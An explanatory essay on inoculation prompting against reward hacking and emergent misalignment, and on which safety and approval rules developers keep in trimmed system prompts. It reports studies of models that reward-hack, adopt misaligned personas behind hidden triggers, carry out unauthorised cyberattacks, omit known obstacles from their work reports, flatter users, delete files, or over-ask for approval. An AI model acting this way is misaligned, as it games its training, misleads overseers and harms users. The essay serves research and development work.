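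Including a chain of thought in the training examples might help for a similar reason, because a wrong answer looks less malicious if the text shows that the user wants one. DeepSeek's rate of misaligned answers under the original instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when its training examples included Qwen's reasoning. But it fell to 6.3% even with the reasoning deleted, so something else accounts for most of the improvement. Answer length may be part of the cause, because the paper describes the length filter inconsistently, as a maximum of eight words in one place and a minimum of 20 in another. Reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B, which gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time with it and 15–16% without it.

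Supervised training on a model's own answers is still not reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues think reward hacking may also be easier to inoculate against than insecure code or a Hitler persona, because models associate reward hacking less strongly with evil.

### How much comes from changing the prompt

If a model learns a behaviour only in the presence of some text, removing that text will hide the behaviour, whatever its content. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, they argue that it accounts for part of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting. They repeated seven experiments from the two papers that introduced the technique and added irrelevant training prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise."

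In most of the experiments, at least one irrelevant prompt suppressed some of what the model had learned. Training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the behaviour the developer wanted to keep as well as the unwanted behaviour.

The researchers then replaced the fixed instruction with many rephrasings, in some cases thousands, so that the model could not rely on one piece of text. The wanted behaviour usually came back, but in most experiments so did much of the unwanted behaviour. We can't tell from this experiment whether rephrasing removed a false benefit or weakened real inoculation by making the instruction harder to learn from.

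Some instructions can also make the finished model look safe only because it has hardly learned anything. For example, if the training data consist of bad medical advice and the instruction asks for bad medical advice, the model may already do everything the examples teach, which leaves almost nothing for training to change.

These experiments used one training run per condition and fairly weak models, and the results varied. Irrelevant prompts suppressed nothing in the Spanish experiment, and placebos did much worse than real inoculation prompts in both founding papers. Riché and Warncke themselves say that when the method works well, it mainly involves real inoculation. It is therefore sensible to train a comparison model with an irrelevant prompt and attribute to the instruction only the improvement beyond that model's.

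### Permission in the weights

A developer might prefer to teach the permission once, before reinforcement learning, so that it also covers later training the developer doesn't control. Jose and Stastny tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on about 56,000 documents they had generated in the style of ordinary web text, which described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They then gave it reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, adapted from ImpossibleBench.

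After learning to hack, the model trained on the documents became more misaligned than a model trained without them. Its combined misalignment score was 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. This happened even though the documents had seemed to work before reinforcement learning, when the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own hacks. The documents had already caused some misalignment by then, mostly in one blackmail scenario, but the difference between the models after reinforcement learning remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

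When the system prompt during training included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the original model still learned to hack, but it scored about the same on misalignment as models that never hacked. The documents had not had this effect.

The model absorbed both sets of documents, but only the second shifted its later learning in the intended direction. Jose and Stastny's explanation is that the first set had to override a link between cheating and wickedness that the model had learned in pretraining. The second set, of about 19,000 documents, created a new link. It described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and the model reasoned more in that way after it learned to hack.

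A prompt also differs from a belief in two ways that may matter here. The prompt is in the context when the model cheats and earns the reward, so it bears directly on that act, while a belief in the weights has an effect only if the model draws on it while writing code. The prompt is also removed after training. If Riché and Warncke are right, part of its benefit comes from the model tying the bad behaviour to the prompt's presence, and a permanent belief gives the model nothing comparable to tie it to. No experiment has yet separated these two explanations. One way to test them could be to leave the permission in the prompt during both training and use, and see how much of the benefit survives. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that some protection survived with the prompt present, so the prompt's absence can't explain all of the benefit.

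The documents may also have failed because there were too few of them. They came to about 200 million tokens, far less than pretraining uses. Jose and Stastny also tested only one model on one set of tasks. Anthropic has reported that synthetic documents improved the alignment of its own models and that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but those documents did not have to persuade a model that cheating is harmless. The prompt does not always work either. Jose and Stastny report that when Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce MacDiarmid's findings, they found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

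### Is hidden misbehaviour still an improvement?

Dubiński and colleagues say that inoculation may still be worthwhile, because it often removes misbehaviour from ordinary conversations and also lowers the rate when a trigger is present. Their insecure-code experiment supports this. These are percentages of misaligned answers from GPT-4.1, trained on code that another model wrote:

| Request in the training data | Ordinary questions | Questions with classroom wording |
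|---|---|---|
| Insecure code with no reason given | 57.7 | 64.1 |
| Insecure code for teaching | 0.2 | 8.0 |

The second model is much safer in both columns. DeepSeek's results were similar in the experiment that ranked trivia answers by probability. When tested with the inoculation instruction, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers at most 8.7% of the time if it had been trained with that instruction, and at least 17.9% if it had not.

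The Hitler persona is the exception, because inoculation raised the rate from 0% to nearly 100% when the instruction was present. Suppose a share t of conversations contains the trigger. The untreated model names itself Hitler in 31% of the others, so the two models do equally badly when:

31 × (1 − t) = 100 × t

This gives t ≈ 24%. If fewer than about a quarter of conversations contained the trigger, inoculation would still reduce the total.

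Safety depends on how easily testers can find bad behaviour as well as how often it occurs. Testers would notice a model that called itself Hitler in 31% of answers, and the developer would not release it. But testers could easily miss a fault that appears only with certain wording, and a user might then find it. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know about the bad training data is unlikely to guess the trigger.

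### Use in production

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude since at least late 2025, as a backstop for reward hacks that it fails to detect. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues, similarly recommends attack-testing the training tasks, monitoring what models do in them, and using general methods such as inoculation for the hacks that get through. They trained a version of Claude Opus to hack its rewards and suggest that this was a plausible cause of its unauthorised cyberattacks, which the starting model never carried out. They expect reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve, and Anthropic also says in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that reducing it is getting harder.

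Anthropic also trains some of this reasoning into the weights. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training, and Jose and Stastny say it explicitly covers inoculation prompting. Anthropic therefore uses both the method that worked in Jose and Stastny's experiment and a much larger version of the one that failed.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' main results come from tests without the training instruction, so they don't show how much conditional misalignment remains after production training. The most relevant prompts to test are those developers already use. A coding agent's system prompt often contains a line such as "Do not hack the tests", which shares most of its words with a permission to hack them. A prompt with the opposite meaning caused no misalignment in GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, but a developer who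 inoculates a model should still test it with the original instruction, with paraphrases of it, with its opposite and with no prompt.

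## Which instructions do developers now delete, and which do they keep?

Developers now delete many instructions about how to do a task, such as when to write a comment or which step to take first. They keep limits on what a model may do without asking, and facts that it could not have learned in training. Their edits are evidence of which prompts have become redundant, but this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models and mostly concerns code quality.

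### The cut to Claude Code's prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for advanced models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the removal caused no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations.

One old rule told the model to write no comments, the notes programmers leave in code for human readers, by default, and never more than one short line. The new prompt tells it to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom". The old rule was sometimes wrong, because a user may prefer more comments and complicated code may need a long one. Anthropic accepted this while its models often wrote incorrect comments. Once a model writes good comments unprompted, the rule prevents few bad comments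 but still suppresses useful ones, so it can do more harm than good.

Other rules guarded against more serious harm. When Anthropic first released Claude Code, it gave the model strong guidance to avoid worst cases such as deleting files, though this guidance didn't suit every situation. It has since deleted many of these constraints and relies on the model's judgement. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether a rule about deleting files was among them, or how often the new models delete files under the shorter prompt.

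The long prompt also contradicted other instructions. In transcripts of its staff's work, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The text in these requests came from the system prompt, the user and skills, which are files of instructions that the agent loads when it needs them. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning.

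The 80% figure overstates how much text Anthropic deleted. The company moved its instructions on code review and verification into skills, and its instructions for using each tool into that tool's description. The agent can still read them, so the unchanged coding scores don't show that it doesn't need them.

*Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a guide from the product-management publication Product Compass, compares captured copies of the prompts that Claude Code sends to different models. The prompt for Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words, including the rules against writing comments and adding abstractions. Anthropic evidently considers these rules redundant for some of its current models but useful for others.

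A business that switches between models may run a prompt trimmed for one model on another. Product Compass reports that Fable 5's safety classifiers pass about 5% of sessions to Opus 4.8, an older model, so developers should test a prompt trimmed for Fable on both.

### OpenAI's advice on old prompts

OpenAI began giving similar advice with GPT-5.5. *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to start over with the smallest prompt that still meets the product's requirements. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that older prompts often spell out the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track. On GPT-5.5, the same detail can add noise, stop the model from finding a better approach, or make its answers mechanical.

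The guide suggests describing the result instead. A customer service prompt, for example, might ask the model to resolve the problem and define success as basing the decision on the company's policy and the customer's account, completing any permitted action before replying, and asking for the smallest missing piece of information if it lacks evidence. OpenAI's template for longer prompts still has a place for safety rules, limits on side effects, and conditions for stopping or asking.

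OpenAI updated its guidance again on 22 July 2026, according to *GPT-5.6's New Prompting Guide* (2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that in a sample of internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%, cut tokens by 41–66% and cut cost by 33–67%. If the gain is real, some of the deleted text was lowering scores, whereas Anthropic found no measurable change, which suggests only that the text it deleted was redundant.

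OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. It doesn't list the instructions it removed, and its advice covers examples and tool descriptions as well as rules, so it's impossible to tell from the figures which kind of deletion helped.

The procedure it recommends would show this. The developer starts with a prompt that works, removes one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and reruns the same tests. Each run measures one group's prompt effect on the current model. However, this can miss the effect of groups that duplicate each other. If the bank's prompt forbids revealing addresses in one place and revealing any personal data in another, deleting either line may change nothing, while deleting both causes leaks. The developer therefore also has to test the final, shortened prompt as a whole.

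Some instructions now push a model too far in a direction it already takes. GPT-5.6 writes more concisely than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI warns that a "Be concise" carried over from an older prompt can make its answers too short. Anthropic similarly warns that a block of text discouraging bullet points and headings can remove structure that the content needs, because Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models. Requests to double-check, which Anthropic advises deleting for Opus 5, also push that model too far.

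Developers also can no longer write the first words of Claude's reply themselves. They used to do this to skip an introduction, for example, or to steer the model past an unnecessary refusal, but Anthropic's API has rejected such requests since the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic says Claude now refuses much more appropriately, so a clearly worded request should be enough. The change also stops developers from using this technique to get past proper refusals, though Anthropic doesn't give that as its reason.

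### Emphatic wording

Older Claude models sometimes failed to use a tool when they should have, so developers wrote lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than older models, and that prompts written to encourage tool use can make them overuse tools. It recommends ordinary wording ("Use this tool when...") and advises deleting lines such as "If in doubt, use [tool]".

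The model of multiplied odds, used earlier for refusals, shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without any instruction searches the web for 20% of the questions where a search would help and 1% of those where it wouldn't. In an older model, the emphatic line multiplies the odds of searching by 8, which raises these rates to 67% and 7%. In a more responsive model, the same line might multiply the odds by 64, which would raise them to 94% and 39%. Softer wording could then work better than deletion, because multiplying the odds by 8 would still be useful.

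Llama 2's default prompt did harm because training had already given the model most of the caution the prompt was meant to add. With Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the prompt itself had a stronger effect than on earlier models.

Although OpenAI advises against emphasis, it tells developers to reserve words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for things that must hold every time, including safety rules, required output fields and forbidden actions. For matters of judgement, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends describing how to decide.

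OpenAI found that repeating safety rules such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" in a prompt could make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe actions that the user expected it to take. OpenAI recommends putting the whole policy in one place and stating each rule once.

GPT-6 Astra can be sensitive to instructions that the developer has forgotten. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that vague or contradictory instructions in a skill file may make the model stop before it has finished. The guide strongly recommends checking skills and files such as AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for coding agents. One of its sample prompts asks the model to name the file that made it stop and quote the relevant line. A model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, so the developer should then delete the line and see whether the model still stops early.

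### Confirmation and approval

The clearest examples of instructions that developers keep are rules about when an agent must ask before acting. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6, without guidance, might delete files, overwrite a shared code history or post to outside services. In its sample prompt, Anthropic lets the model edit files and run tests freely, but asks it to check with the user before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people. It also tells the model not to get round an obstacle by skipping safety checks or discarding unfamiliar files, which may be someone's unfinished work.

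Under OpenAI's sample policy for GPT-5.6, if the user asks for an explanation, a review or a plan, the model reports back without changing anything. If the user wants something built or fixed, the model can make local changes and run harmless tests without asking. It must ask before taking destructive actions, making purchases, changing outside systems or greatly expanding the task.

A model can learn from training to be careful with deletions in general, but not whether a particular user still needs a particular folder, so rules about approval will probably outlast rules about coding style. How detailed the prompt needs to be still depends on the model.

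GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often than earlier models, so OpenAI offers prompts that tell it to keep going until the work is finished and to treat "can you..." as an order. The prompts also tell it to prepare a change completely before asking the user to approve it, and not to add warnings or approval steps because of "hypothetical risk". A developer who carried over several "ask first" lines from GPT-5.6 would strengthen the behaviour OpenAI is trying to reduce.

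The sample prompts still make an exception for actions that are "clearly destructive or irreversible", but they leave the model to judge which actions those are. They also state that it needs no permission for anything the task strongly implies. OpenAI has some evidence that Astra can act safely with this much discretion. It reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorisation, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompting guide gives no comparable count with and without the new sample prompts, and a developer would need one before adopting them for an agent that can do serious damage.

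Anthropic is revising its advice as well. Its list of differences between Claude Fable 5.2 and earlier models includes approvals, caution that builds up, and prompts designed for earlier models. Anthropic also says that it measured each technique it describes for a named model on that model, and that developers should test the technique before using it on another. The confirmation prompt for Opus 4.6 is therefore a reasonable starting point for a newer Claude model, but Anthropic's measurements don't show that a newer model needs it.

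### Facts about the deployment

A model's weights can't contain anything that happened after its training data end, so Claude's prompt has to supply recent facts. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the Claude Opus 5 system prompt about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026, withdrew access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The notice tells Claude that it has no other source for these events and should confirm them if a user asks. Without the notice, Claude might deny that the suspension had happened.

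Facts about the product are also worth keeping in the prompt. Anthropic recommends telling the model which version of Claude it is if the product needs it to identify itself correctly. It also suggests telling an agent when the surrounding software will automatically condense a long conversation, because an agent that doesn't know this may wrap up its work early as it approaches its context limit.

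The software around a model can make this kind of text redundant, though more training doesn't. OpenAI tells developers to drop the current date from prompts for GPT-5.5, which already has the date in Coordinated Universal Time, and to add one only if the product depends on a different date, such as a user's local date or the day a policy takes effect. Facts in prompts also go out of date. The Product Compass guide describes a review of 166 instruction files in which Fable 5 found a fixed date that was giving every session the wrong day.

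### Prompts as temporary repairs

A company can change a prompt within hours, which makes prompts useful when a newly trained model turns out to have a fault. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the damage until it could restore the previous version of the model, which it began doing the next day. It later said that changes in training had probably caused the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

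A more recent fault concerns honesty about unfinished work. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For example, an agent might not mention that a file it needed was missing.

A newer model can thus behave worse than an older one in some respects, so the need for safety prompts doesn't fall steadily with each release. A company building its own agent on GPT-6.2 could instruct the agent to list any failed steps and any files it couldn't open in every final report, then test whether this instruction reduces the omissions.

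Developers sometimes delete a corrective instruction when they release a new model. The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 told the model to number each letter or word when a user asked it to count them. The prompts for the Claude 4 models, three months later, left this out. Better training probably explains the deletion, although the prompts alone don't rule out that Anthropic stopped caring about the fault. That instruction concerned accuracy, and Anthropic's prompt updates on self-harm and child safety, described earlier, have been slower to become unnecessary.

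An instruction added to fix a problem can easily stay in a prompt after everyone has forgotten why it is there. Product Compass recommends dating any instruction that adjusts for a particular model's behaviour. It would also help to record the test that the model failed, so that someone can rerun it on the next model before deleting the instruction. Anthropic's *为 Claude Fable 5 编写提示*, the Chinese edition of its guide to Fable 5, calls a large jump in ability a good time to reassess which instructions, tools and safeguards are still necessary.

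### What a coding score can miss

Anthropic's and OpenAI's main results measure how well their agents write code. An agent can pass every test and still delete an unrelated file, so an unchanged score after developers remove a safety rule is weak evidence that the rule was redundant.

Rare harms are hard to count even when testers look for them. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without deleting a file it shouldn't, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would complete 1,000 tasks without a wrongful deletion about 5% of the time. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports some kinds of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, far below what such a test could detect.

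To compare a prompt with and without a rule, the number of tasks a tester needs for each version is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harm with the rule and p₂ the rate without it. The factor 7.85 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If deleting a rule doubled the rate of harm from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 2 in 10,000, the tester would need to run about 235,000 tasks with each prompt, and only about 24 more of them would end in harm without the rule than with it.

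The difference is much easier to detect on tasks that give the agent a reason to break the rule. If removing the rule raises the rate of violations on such tasks from 5% to 10%, about 430 tasks with each prompt are enough. The bank could ask its assistant to tidy up duplicate customer records, where deleting both copies is the quickest way to clear the warning on the screen. The results would show whether the line "Ask before deleting a customer record" still has an effect, but not how often the assistant destroys records in ordinary work.
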